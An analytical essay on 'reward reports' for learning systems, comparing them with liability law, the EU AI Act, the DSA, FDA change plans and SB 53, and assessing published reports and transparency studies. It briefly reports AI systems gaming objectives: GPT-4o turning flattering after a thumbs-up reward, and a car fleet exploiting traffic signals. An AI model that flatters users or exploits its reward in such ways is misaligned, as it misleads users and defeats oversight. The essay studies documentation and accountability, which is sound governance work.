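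A reward report would help courts apply the "rule of reason", under which American judges weigh a practice's harm to competition against its benefits. When a company proves a benefit, its opponent can argue that a less restrictive design would have achieved it too. A list of the designs the company had rejected would help the court assess that argument.

Otherwise the resemblance matters little. A thermostat has control feedback but no market power, and a company can dominate a market with software that hardly reacts to anything. Antitrust cases depend on a company's position in its market, which the template doesn't cover.

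Administrative law governs how public agencies make and justify decisions. The white paper gives the example of a government that uses a vendor's system to decide when businesses should close during a pandemic. The officials don't know what technical choices went into the system, and the vendor lacks the expertise to judge when the system is suitable. A Reward Report would record what the officials asked for and what the vendor decided on its own.

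Gilbert and colleagues also draw on Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz's proposal that courts treat some vendors' systems as part of the government, subject to the same constitutional limits. A court would ask whether the system does a job that traditionally belongs only to government, whether the state pushed the company into doing it, and how closely the state and the company are entwined.

Whether administrative law applies to a system depends much more on who runs it and for whom than on the kind of feedback. Administrative law suits the freeway controller, which a state agency oversees, but not the app that leads video-makers to turn to outrage by promoting it. The feedback is exogenous in both cases, but no agency is involved with the app.

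### Rejected alternatives and negligence

The liability argument is the strongest of the three. Under strict liability, a producer pays for the harm its product does, however careful the producer was. Under negligence, the injured person has to show that the producer failed to take reasonable care to prevent a harm it could have foreseen. The maker of a learning system can often reply that nobody could have predicted what the system would learn. Gilbert and colleagues think a dated record of the alternatives and their risks would undermine that reply.

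The American judge Learned Hand put the test for negligence into a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it, and $L$ the size of the loss. Courts seldom calculate this, but it shows what a record would change.

Suppose the self-driving car that plans only one second ahead brakes hard at stop signs and causes collisions that cost \$5 million. A longer horizon would have cost \$200,000 to develop. The company argues that the risk of such collisions had looked like 1%, so the expected loss was only \$50,000 and didn't justify the expense. Then the other side produces a reward report from a year earlier: "We considered a four-second horizon and rejected it because of the cost. We put the risk of rear-end collisions at about 10%." At that risk,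 the expected loss is \$500,000, more than the longer horizon would have cost, and the company looks negligent.

The same entry would help with a claim that the car's design was defective. In many American states, the injured person has to show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design. Without inside information, they may need to pay an expert to invent one. In this entry, the company's own engineers have described such a design and estimated its cost.

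A series of dated reports could also help a court divide the blame by showing who knew what at each point. Gilbert and colleagues describe a fleet of cars that learns to exploit the traffic signals in a residential area. The designers may be at fault if they never documented this behaviour, the city planners if they read about the risk and allowed the fleet in anyway, and the fleet's managers if they hid the warning.

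### A reason not to write it down

An obvious objection is that no sensible company would write such an entry. Gilbert and colleagues nearly concede this when they write that explicit reasoning could shift the burden of liability onto the producer.

Suppose a company faces a 10% chance of a \$10 million claim, which it would lose 30% of the time without a record and 60% of the time with one. Its expected loss without a record is

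$$0.1 \times 0.3 \times 10 = 0.3$$

or \$300,000. With a record it is \$600,000, unless writing the record also makes the accident less likely. The company breaks even only if the chance of a claim falls from 10% to 5%. So a record that prevented a third of all accidents would be good for the public and bad for the company that kept it.

A record can also protect a company by showing that it looked for dangers and made a reasonable choice. Engineers put things in writing anyway, and an internal document called "Radar Saves Us" may look worse in court than a calm comparison of sensors. American evidence law also gives some protection to changelog entries about repairs made after an accident. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, nobody can use such a repair to prove negligence, since companies might otherwise avoid making repairs. But the rule doesn't cover an alternative that the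 company rejected before the accident, and many courts don't apply it to the investigation that led to the repair.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, puts some pressure on companies to disclose their records. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. But a company that never wrote anything down has nothing to disclose. The most reliable remedy is to make the record compulsory, so that careful companies are not at a disadvantage for keeping one.

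### What the EU AI Act asks for

The AI Act does this for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used for hiring, education, border control and the safe management of road traffic, as well as AI in some regulated products. A video app, a film site or a general chatbot normally falls outside the category.

A European version of the freeway controller would probably fall inside it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act so that software used solely for non-safety purposes, such as efficiency or convenience, isn't a safety component. That exclusion doesn't apply to any system whose failure would endanger people, which surely includes one that recommends accelerations to cars on a freeway.

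In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, *Article 11* requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. *Annex IV* lists the contents, and many of them resemble entries in a reward report:

| Annex IV | Closest entry in the template |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose and version | Purpose |
| Key design choices, with their rationale and assumptions | Implementation and environment |
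| What the system is "designed to optimise for", and the relevance of its parameters | Reward |
| Why the performance metrics are appropriate | Performance metrics |
| Foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk | Known failure modes |
| Changes planned in advance, and relevant changes over the system's lifetime | Changelog |
| The plan for monitoring after release | Oversight metrics |

Annex IV also calls for data requirements in the form of datasheets. Most of what Gilbert and colleagues wanted in 2022 is therefore becoming compulsory for some systems, under another name.

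The duty on optimisation is vague, however. The freeway controller's provider could write that it is "designed to optimise traffic flow while maintaining safe distances", or it could give the formula and explain that ten tailgating cars lower the reward as much as losing 1 metre per second of speed. Both descriptions state what the system optimises. "Parameters" might mean the weights in the reward, the inputs or the model's internal settings. Annex IV requires the rationale behind key choices but not a list of the alternatives, although the alternatives matter most for negligence. A provider can justify a one-second horizon without mentioning that anybody had suggested four seconds.

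Software teams don't usually already have suitable documents. For *RAD-AI*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) asked six software architects to score how well standard documentation formats cover Annex IV. The popular arc42 template averaged 7.3 points out of 20, and 18.5 with the paper's eight proposed additions. The test was small, and it measured whether a format has room for the information, not whether the result would satisfy a regulator.

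One addition is a decision record that is closer to a reward report than Annex IV is. In the example given, engineers choose a route-planning method, name the two they rejected, and commit to retraining if the average error exceeds 5.5 minutes for three days in a row. Companies could use this format for Annex IV, but the law doesn't require it.

### Feedback loops, planned changes and monitoring

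Article 15 has the Act's clearest rule on feedback loops. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, its developers must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs, and deal with any loops that remain.

The freeway controller's dwindling data on diesel vehicles may have been such a loop. But the rule covers only systems that "continue to learn", which *Recital 128*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes as adapting automatically. The freeway's overseers retrained their controller by hand after regular meetings, so a provider in their position could argue that the rule didn't apply.

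The rule is also a poor fit for exogenous feedback. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) find several shortcomings in the Article's rules and interpret robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance. By that standard, the freeway controller could be perfectly robust, because its performance may well have improved as the lorries left.

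Under *Article 43*, a provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system must have it reassessed for conformity with the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn, the same Article exempts changes that the provider defined at the first assessment and described in its documentation. This gives providers a good reason to think about changes in advance, but the exemption's effect depends heavily on how wide a range of changes they can claim.

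For example, the controller's provider might plan to adjust the weight on close following between 0.05 and 0.2. At 0.05, the penalty for twenty tailgating cars would equal the penalty for losing 1 metre per second of speed. At 0.2, it would take only five cars. An assessor who saw only the two weights could mistake this for a modest change and approve a fourfold shift in how the controller trades safety against speed.

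Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, to check that it still complies with the Act. Data on accidents would clearly count, but a provider might conclude that it wasn't responsible for monitoring lorries on residential streets. The Omnibus also dropped a plan for a binding template. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, and that template could easily include a question about effects on people who don't use the system.

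Updating a document can also destroy evidence that later readers need, if each version overwrites the last. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025), a set of templates for the Act, recommends treating every version as a fixed record so that people can reconstruct past results. Annex IV requires a description of relevant changes, but a description written two years later is weaker evidence than the original version.

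### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union blamed late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Documentation of general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
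| Articles 43 and 72 | Formally in force, but with little to act on until the rules below apply |
| Articles 11 and 15 for listed uses, such as hiring and road traffic | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 11 and 15 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

Articles 43 and 72 have an unusual status because the amended timetable in *Article 113* delays only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Those sections include the definition of a high-risk system, and without it Articles 43 and 72 have almost nothing to regulate. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, therefore gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

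Even then, the Act will largely exempt older systems. A company that releases a hiring tool in November 2027 must comply only if it later makes significant changes to the tool's design, and it can keep selling new copies of the same model until then. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This approach suits products that stay the same after sale better than it suits software. A hiring tool can behave quite differently after three years of retraining on its own choices, even if nobody has changed its design.

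### Who may read the documents

Providers write the documentation for national authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess some products. For most of the listed uses, including road traffic, the provider does the assessment itself, so no outsider has to read the file before release. The provider must keep the file available to the authorities for ten years under the Act's record-keeping rules, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*.

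Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can also obtain documents they need, but only through the market surveillance authority, which gets them from the provider. The Commission's AI Office alone enforces the rules for AI built into the largest online platforms, and for many systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. The Omnibus lets the Office's officials enter a company's premises, copy records and demand explanations. A company that refuses can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it does not comply.

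The Act gives residents much less. If Emeryville were in Europe, its residents could complain to the market surveillance authority about the lorries, but they couldn't read the controller's file. Systems for managing infrastructure don't appear in the Act's public database, because their providers register them at national level, and the right to an explanation of decisions made with high-risk AI doesn't cover these systems. Gilbert and colleagues wanted affected communities to challenge design choices directly, but the Act mostly leaves this to officials acting for them.

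Companies that build on other companies' models may not know enough about those models to comply with the Act. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with an Italian bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for developers of hiring software. Such software might use another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The software's seller is responsible for compliance, but the model's developer may not supply the technical information the seller needs. If the developer had begun rewarding the model for agreeable answers, the seller could describe its own scoring rules accurately and still not know why applicants with boastful CVs were doing better.

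### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and these rules already apply. In almost the same words as Annex IV, Annex XI requires the developer to document the training process, the key design choices and what the model is "designed to optimise for". The developer must keep this documentation current and give it to the AI Office on request. A separate annex lists what the developer must give companies that build on the model. That list doesn't include the optimisation target, and this omission explains part of the hiring company's problem.

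Developers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Its documentation form has one box for the training process, including what the model optimises, and another for how and why the developer made its main choices. A few hundred words are enough for each. The form's sample answer describes a model that first learns to predict the next word and then trains on human preferences to become more useful.

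That sample answer would have been true of GPT-4o both before and after the April 2025 update that made it more flattering. It doesn't mention thumbs-up ratings, weights or the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A regulator could ask for more, but would first need a reason to suspect that the rewards had changed.

Two other parts of the Code come closer to a reward report. Signatories promise to keep old versions of their documentation for ten years. For the most advanced models, they also send the AI Office a safety report that describes how they intend the model to behave. When they revise the report, they send a changelog with dates and reasons. The changelog covers changes to the safety report, so a new reward would appear in it only if the developer thought it affected a serious risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025. Meta refused,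 and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which does not include the form.

### Recommender systems

X's feed and YouTube's recommendations come under another European law, the Digital Services Act. Article 27 requires online platforms, except small ones, to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must state which criteria matter most and why, and describe any options users have to change the parameters.

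This is the only rule discussed here that requires companies to tell the public something about the weights in a ranking, but it doesn't require them to publish any numbers. A platform could truthfully write "We give particular importance to replies, because conversation is central to our service", then halve the weight of a reply, as Twitter apparently did, without changing that sentence.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services pose to areas such as public debate, children and mental health, including how their recommender systems contribute to those risks. They must do this every year and before introducing features likely to have a critical impact. They must pay for independent audits and explain the design and logic of their algorithms to regulators who ask.

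These assessments come closest to addressing exogenous feedback because they cover effects on society as well as whether the software works. But they are yearly, and a system's weights may change every few weeks. If a platform raised the weight on replies in February and lowered it in October, its next assessment might describe a harm without connecting it to either change. A changelog would record the dates of both changes.

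### Medical devices that change

American regulators have the most developed method for approving changes in advance. The maker of a medical device normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for software that improves with new data. In December 2022, Congress confirmed that the FDA could approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without applying again.

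FDA guidance divides a plan into three parts. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, and assesses the benefits and risks. A plan for software that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided the updated version finds at least 92% of the cases in a test set.

A version that falls short of such a limit can still pass the test by luck. Suppose the test set contains 200 collapsed lungs and a new version must find at least 184. A version with a true detection rate of 90% will find about 180 on average, but it will reach 184 about one time in five. If the maker tests four such versions, each on fresh images, the chance that at least one passes is about 60%. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require a larger test, and the record should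 include the versions that failed.

The plans improve on the reward reports' update triggers, which were often as loose as "a large change". The maker has to set a numerical limit before it knows the result, and can't release an update that fails to meet it. But the method suits changes whose effects a laboratory can measure. An equivalent limit would be hard to write for a news feed, where the main question is how millions of people will respond. The plans also concern whether the device still works as intended, so a maker could meet every limit while doctors slowly lost the habit of looking at the X-rays themselves.

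### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Developers with annual revenue above \$500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these risks as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over \$1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, developers must also publish a report that includes the model's intended uses.

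The law does not require developers to disclose what a model optimises. It does require something like a changelog for safety frameworks. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the developer can change a model's reward without telling anyone, unless this alters something the law covers, such as its assessment of catastrophic risk. The law would be very unlikely to cover flattery on the scale of April 2025.

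### The entries that remain voluntary

The last column of this table lists what a good reward report would include but none of these rules clearly requires:

| Report entry | Closest legal duty | Not required by any of these rules |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | AI Act; intended uses under SB 53 | A record of who disagreed with it |
| Reward | AI Act, Annexes IV and XI | The formula, in a document the public can read |
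| Weights | Main parameters under the Digital Services Act | The numbers |
| Rejected alternatives | Rationale for key choices under the AI Act | The alternatives themselves |
| Metrics used to approve updates | Test results under the AI Act and FDA plans | Business metrics and how managers trade them off |
| Exogenous feedback | Yearly risk assessments by the largest platforms | Regular checks on outsiders, for most other products |
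| Update triggers | Substantial modification under the AI Act; limits in FDA plans | Limits on effects outside the system |
| Changelog | Relevant changes under the AI Act; the Code's safety reports | A public entry for each change of reward, with the expected effect |

The AI Act and the FDA both require many tests, so it is easy to miss the gap in what they require for approving updates. OpenAI also tested its GPT-4o update, but mistakenly released it despite its testers' doubts. A regulator with a complete Annex XI file could have learned what the model was trained to do, but the file would have had no obvious place to record the decision to release it.

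## What the published reports contain and whether such documents work

A company that wanted to go beyond its legal duties and publish a reward report could copy four examples, all by Gilbert and colleagues. One describes an imaginary freeway deployment. They reconstructed two others, on MovieLens and DeepMind's programs, from published accounts. The fourth, on BlenderBot 3, is the best trial of the format because the public was using the chatbot at the time and its developers at Meta helped with the report.

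### The BlenderBot 3 report

Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022. Users could give each reply a thumbs up or down and pick a reason for disliking it, and Meta planned to use these ratings to improve the bot. Meta also published a technical paper, a model card and, according to the project's web page, ParlAI's *BlenderBot 3*, a logbook of the bot's development. All this material should have made it easier for outsiders to complete a reward report on BlenderBot 3 than on any other company's chatbot.

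The most useful entry covers the validity of Meta's tests. Users reacted positively to 4% of replies from the largest version of the bot. They marked 1.15% as off topic and 1.1% as nonsensical, and chose the other complaints less often. Roughly nine replies in ten therefore drew no reaction. Gilbert and colleagues suspect that people rated only the best and worst replies.

If users reported every off-topic or nonsensical reply, 2.25% of replies had one of these faults, but if they reported only one in ten, the true figure was 22.5%. The ratings alone can't distinguish between these cases. They were also supposed to become training data, so unreported faults would have affected both what the bot learned and how Meta judged it.

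Before the release, Meta paid crowdworkers to chat with BlenderBot 3 and its predecessors. Of these workers, 46.4% rated the largest version as knowledgeable, compared with 22.9% for BlenderBot 2. But each conversation had only 15 messages, seven or eight of them from the bot. BlenderBot 3 has a long-term memory of what its users have told it, and conversations this short could not reveal faults that develop over weeks, such as returning to a subject the user would rather forget.

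Meta also asked crowdworkers to judge a sample of users' conversations. The crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the users' likes and 79% of their dislikes, but often for different reasons. They complained far more often than users that the smallest version of the bot was off topic, while users were more likely to find it rude. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have had different cultural ideas of rudeness. A reward based on the users' complaints would teach the bot more about avoiding rudeness, and less about staying on topic, than one based on the crowdworkers' complaints.

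All these figures come from Meta's own paper. Gilbert and colleagues connected them by pointing out that weak ratings would damage both the training and the testing. They also asked two good questions that Meta's documents didn't answer: how Meta would weigh users' ratings against the paid labels from the original training, and how it would update its detector for malicious users once those users learned to avoid it.

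The entry on the reward is disappointing because it gives only "minimizing safety risk", with no formula or weights. A bot that answered every message with the same polite refusal would do very well by that standard. Elsewhere the report lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as performance metrics, along with software that detects unsafe messages, sensitive topics and malicious users, but it doesn't explain how Meta combined them, so readers still can't tell what the reward was.

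### Gaps in the BlenderBot 3 and MuZero reports

The report on DeepMind's programs, which ends with MuZero, has almost the opposite strengths:

| Entry | BlenderBot 3 | DeepMind's programs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Lower safety risk, without a formula | Share of games won |
| Environment | "Online environment, personal computers" | The rules of Go, and other games seen as images |
| Measurement | Blank | The full board or a picture of the screen |
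| Data flow | Retraining planned, but no dates or details of the data | "Not well documented" |
| Engineering tricks | Blank | "Not documented" |
| Validity of tests | Detailed and critical | Blank |
| Changelog | No updates to the bot by January 2023 | "N/A" |

Outsiders could fill in the reward entry for a game without help because winning is the obvious reward. They had much more trouble with the entries on data flow and engineering tricks, which depend on what the developers did from day to day. Meta's engineers would hardly have needed the qualifier "to my knowledge", which appears in the BlenderBot report's environment entry with the claim that the bot can't be built into other software.

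The companies themselves may not have had some of the missing information. Gilbert and colleagues found neither a public retraining schedule for BlenderBot 3 nor clear criteria for deciding when to retrain it. Meta may have kept its plan private, or it may not have had one. A blank entry looks the same in both cases, so authors should write "the company has not decided" or "the company declined to answer" when they know which is true.

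Neither report is a proper test of the changelog. The only dated event in BlenderBot's changelog is Meta's release of OPT-IML in December 2022, which the entry describes as a separate project. The published version stops a month later. The DeepMind report was supposed to get a new edition whenever DeepMind released another game-playing AI. DeepMind presented DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego, in 2022, but the changelog was still empty in the March 2023 revision of the paper.

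Gilbert and colleagues call the changelog the key difference between reward reports and other machine learning documentation. But it has been tested most fully in a fictional story about a freeway and in a history of MovieLens that outsiders compiled afterwards. Those outsiders knew which changes had turned out to matter, which a team keeping a changelog as it works has to guess.

### Who has adopted the format

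No company appears to have published a reward report on its own running system, though some may keep similar records internally. Very few reward reports are public compared with model cards. One group of researchers analysed 32,000 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

In January 2026 the website of Gilbert and colleagues linked to their papers, a blank template and a public repository for contributions. It listed no finished reports, and still carried an advertisement for an intern to help write some. One biography on the team page described the summer of 2021 as upcoming, so it was written before the first paper on reward reports came out. The neglected website is weak evidence about the merits of reward reports, but it suggests that nobody has been actively promoting them.

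The format has had a little more success in teaching. Hugging Face's *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, written by Nathan Lambert for an online course, presents the changelog and update triggers to students of reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that many of the most influential systems belong to private companies with little regulation, and concludes that "the burden of documentation falls on the public". In the BlenderBot report, outsiders could criticise the tests but couldn't find out how Meta had defined the reward, even with the company's cooperation and an unusual amount of published material.

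Model cards probably spread more easily than reward reports because they help developers attract users. Someone choosing between two models on Hugging Face sees the card on the same page as the download button. A reward report describes a running service, and many of its intended readers are regulators and critics, who aren't choosing a product. Companies therefore have less to gain from writing one.

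### What studies of AI documents have measured

There are few reward reports to study, so most of the evidence concerns other kinds of document. In *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed work on AI documentation for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil rights organisation. They found 37 proposed methods and 21 studies with evidence on how documentation works in practice.

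Winecoff and Bogen looked at four ways in which documents might help: informing people about a system's uses and risks, helping teams work together, prompting developers to think about ethics, and reinforcing good habits. The studies gave "mixed support" for these benefits. They conclude that organisations should design their documents for particular readers and check regularly whether the documents are working.

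It is hard to test whether a document prevents harm. Suppose one update in ten causes a serious problem, and writing a reward report halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 430 updates with reports and 430 without, assigned at random. Few companies would agree to that, so researchers usually measure something easier, such as whether the documents exist and how complete they are.

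Each year, Stanford researchers score the transparency of companies that build foundation models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of that fall may come from changes in method. The project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the researchers made several of their 100 indicators harder and that four of the 13 companies were new to the index. If those four averaged 20, for example, the other nine would have averaged about 49, and about half of the fall would come from the choice of companies.

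Rankings within a year are more informative, since every company faces the same questions. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* compares the six companies that the index has scored every year. Their rankings show that good documentation in one year doesn't guarantee good documentation two years later. Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second-to-last in 2025, while AI21 Labs rose from second-to-last to first. Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model, and Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned the delay.

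In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face and documents for five leading models, and found 947 different section titles. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, but only about 65% had anything on safety tests, often without much detail.

They then built a program to score the public documents of 50 models. It searches the web for each topic, and three language models vote on whether the information is detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Each model can earn up to 4 points for documenting each of deceptive behaviour, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and child safety, so each topic is worth 200 points across all 50 models. The models lost 148 points for deceptive behaviour, 124 for hallucinations and 116 for child safety.

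Mamirov and colleagues used Annex IV of the EU's AI Act as a baseline for their scoring scheme. That annex covers what a system is "designed to optimise for", but the scheme has no item for the reward. Sycophancy is worth 2 points out of 100. OpenAI could have got full marks for its documents in April 2025 without mentioning that it had started to reward thumbs-up ratings.

### Changes that companies don't announce

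A reward report is supposed to change along with the system, so evidence on updates is more relevant than evidence on documents written at release. Mamirov and colleagues assert that documents rarely keep up with models, but they don't measure this. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) come closer to doing so in *Silent Updates*. They call an update silent if it noticeably changes how a system behaves and the company doesn't disclose the change with a named version and a date.

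They scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API, the interface by which other software uses a model. Abraham and Bucknall wrote the questions before they began scoring. One person gave all the scores, a co-author then checked the evidence, and archived web pages helped where companies had altered their documentation. The average was 16.4 points out of 37. The results show a steep drop from general information to information that an outsider could use to check a claim:

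| What an outsider can find | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| A changelog or release notes | 8 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| A documented way to keep using one exact version | 5 |
| Notes on changes to an existing model's behaviour | 3 or 4 (the paper gives both) |
| Notes that point out changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| The exact version used in the safety tests | 1, in part |
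| A way to confirm that the model in use is the one tested | 0 |

DeepSeek's case shows why a name isn't enough to identify a model. Developers could use "deepseek-chat" for 19 months, during which DeepSeek replaced the model behind that name through ten documented releases. The release notes recorded the changes, but developers couldn't have learned of them from the name alone.

OpenAI's GPT-5 has the same problem despite much fuller documentation. Its system card describes tests of "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers use versions with dates in their names, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card doesn't link the two sets of names. Outsiders therefore can't tell which version received the improved sycophancy score that OpenAI reported after making sycophancy part of the reward.

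Chatbots are harder to trace than APIs. None of the seven companies in the study that run both discloses which dated version its chatbot uses, and only Mistral includes chatbot changes in its changelog for developers. The same model can also behave differently on another host. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies its own content filters to OpenAI's models by default. A reward report should name the service as well as the model, because such filters can hide or change the behaviour that training produced.

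These results show that outsiders would often be unable to tell whether a silent update had taken place, but they don't show how many did. None of the questions is about rewards, so a company could get a perfect score while keeping every reward secret. OpenAI's release note of 25 April 2025 was dated and named GPT-4o, so the update was arguably disclosed, but the note left out the new reward.

The scores also depend heavily on the questions, as a comparison of the two rankings shows:

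| Company | Transparency Index 2025, among six companies | *Silent Updates*, among nine |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 1st | 8th |
| OpenAI | 5th | 1st |
| Meta | 6th | 9th |

Mamirov and colleagues, meanwhile, put Meta in their leading group, with about 80%. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a company can describe its training data well and its updates badly. But a single "transparency" grade is a poor guide to whether anyone could learn what a system optimises.

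### Cost and automatic upkeep

Companies often object that detailed records take too much time. Mamirov and colleagues agree that good documentation is expensive, because safety tests, data records and version histories all need staff. The information is also scattered, because engineers, safety teams and communications departments keep separate notes.

A large platform has enough staff to do the writing. If engineers change a feed's weights twice every working day, they make about 500 changes a year. At half an hour for each entry, the changelog takes 250 hours, a little over six weeks of one person's time. If software records the date, the old and new weights and the engineer's name, and the engineer spends three minutes writing the reason, the changelog takes only 25 hours. A small research group might find even that a nuisance, but it probably makes far fewer changes.

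Mamirov and colleagues spent less than \$3 scoring all 50 models automatically, so regulators and journalists could afford to repeat the exercise every month. But the program can only find what companies have already published, and the paper doesn't compare its scores with those of human graders. A company could make better use of a similar program by having it search the code for changes to the reward and alert someone when the changelog has no matching entry.

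Winecoff and Bogen list the degree of automation among the trade-offs that organisations have to consider. The main hoped-for benefit of writing documentation is that it makes people think. If a language model drafts the reason for a change, it may produce a sensible paragraph that doesn't describe anybody's reasoning, and the engineer can approve it without thinking the change through. It makes sense to automate the dates and numbers, which people copy unreliably, and to leave the reasons and predictions to whoever made the decision.

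### Commercial secrecy

A rival could learn a lot from a complete reward report. It might learn from the weights which user behaviour the company has found valuable, and the list of rejected designs could save it months of failed experiments. Mamirov and colleagues say that companies want to protect their training methods, data sources and architecture.

This is a reason not to publish everything, but it isn't a reason not to write it down. Winecoff and Bogen distinguish documentation from transparency, since a company can keep thorough records for its own staff without publishing them. GPT-4o's release managers could have learned from an internal report that they had no test for sycophancy. Such a report would do nothing for users, but it avoids the commercial objection.

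Outsiders could get a summary while auditors see the rest in confidence. A feed's exact weights could be handled in much the same way. Secrecy is easiest to justify for methods that took years to develop, and a reward report can leave out most of those.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests another reason companies leave information out. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all ranked in the middle. The researchers think that large companies want to avoid embarrassingly low scores but have little incentive to earn high ones. If that is right, better templates won't help much, and customers or regulators would have to ask for the missing information.

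### Box-ticking

Any form can be filled in without telling the reader anything. In the DeepMind report, the entry on tests before release mentions "multiple internal evaluations" but gives no results. The entry on performance standards is "N/A" in both the DeepMind and MovieLens reports. The format's inventors had good reason to make it look useful, so a compliance department with a deadline would probably write less informative entries.

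Scoring documents may encourage companies to write for the score, as Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge. They respond that their program gives more credit for specific information than for vague statements, and they expect comparisons with rivals and earlier versions to expose selective disclosure. This helps against empty entries, but the program judges how detailed an answer is, so a detailed false answer could still score well.

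An auditor with access to the company's records could compare a sample of entries with what the engineers actually did. If a changelog has 200 entries and 20 are false, an auditor who checks ten at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one false entry. Checking thirty raises the chance to about 97%. A few days' work would therefore make careless or dishonest entries risky.

However, sampling the changelog can't reveal changes that nobody entered. The MovieLens changelog leaves out the popularity term, but it would still pass such a check if all its entries were true. The auditor also has to pick changes from the software's version history and look for each one in the report. Companies would then have to give auditors access to the code as well as the document, which makes the audit more expensive and brings back the worry about secrets.

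### Can outsiders check the claims?

Without an auditor, the public has to rely on testing the system's behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict such testing in their terms of service. Cohere explicitly forbids benchmarking, or running standard tests to compare systems. The other five prohibit using their services to build or support competing products, which might also rule out independent tests. Cohere came second in the study on points, so a company can document its models comparatively well and still forbid others to benchmark them.

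Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who run such tests in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the company. They also propose three kinds of trigger for disclosure:

- If an update changes a model's abilities or its refusals by more than a set amount, or gives it a dangerous new ability, the company has to repeat its safety evaluation.
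- If its answers to a large, fixed set of prompts drift too far, the company has to update its documents.
- If the company changes a part of the running system, such as the system prompt or a safety filter, it has to record this within a fixed time.

The list of parts doesn't include the reward, which is used during training, so a new reward would show up only through its effects on the model. With enough prompts about bad business plans, the drift trigger might have caught the flattering version of GPT-4o. It would miss a change that affected only long conversations, and companies might learn to keep their models' answers steady on the test prompts while other answers drifted. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly and keeping some of them private. A simpler addition to reward reports would be a fourth trigger that required an entry whenever the company changed a reward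 or its weight.

Linking each record to an exact version would make all of this easier, and the technology already exists. Replicate, a company that runs other developers' models, identifies every version by a content hash, a short code calculated from the files that changes if any file changes even slightly. Someone who notes the code during a test can ask for the same version a year later. Readers of a document that includes the code know which version it describes, though they still have to trust Replicate to run the version they ask for.

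A company could publish the hash of its reward code and training instructions in the same way, without publishing the files. If a court or regulator later obtained the files, anyone could recalculate the hash from them and confirm that the company hadn't changed them since. The hash wouldn't prove that the company had used those files to train the model. An auditor would have to see the training logs, or repeat part of the training run, to establish that.
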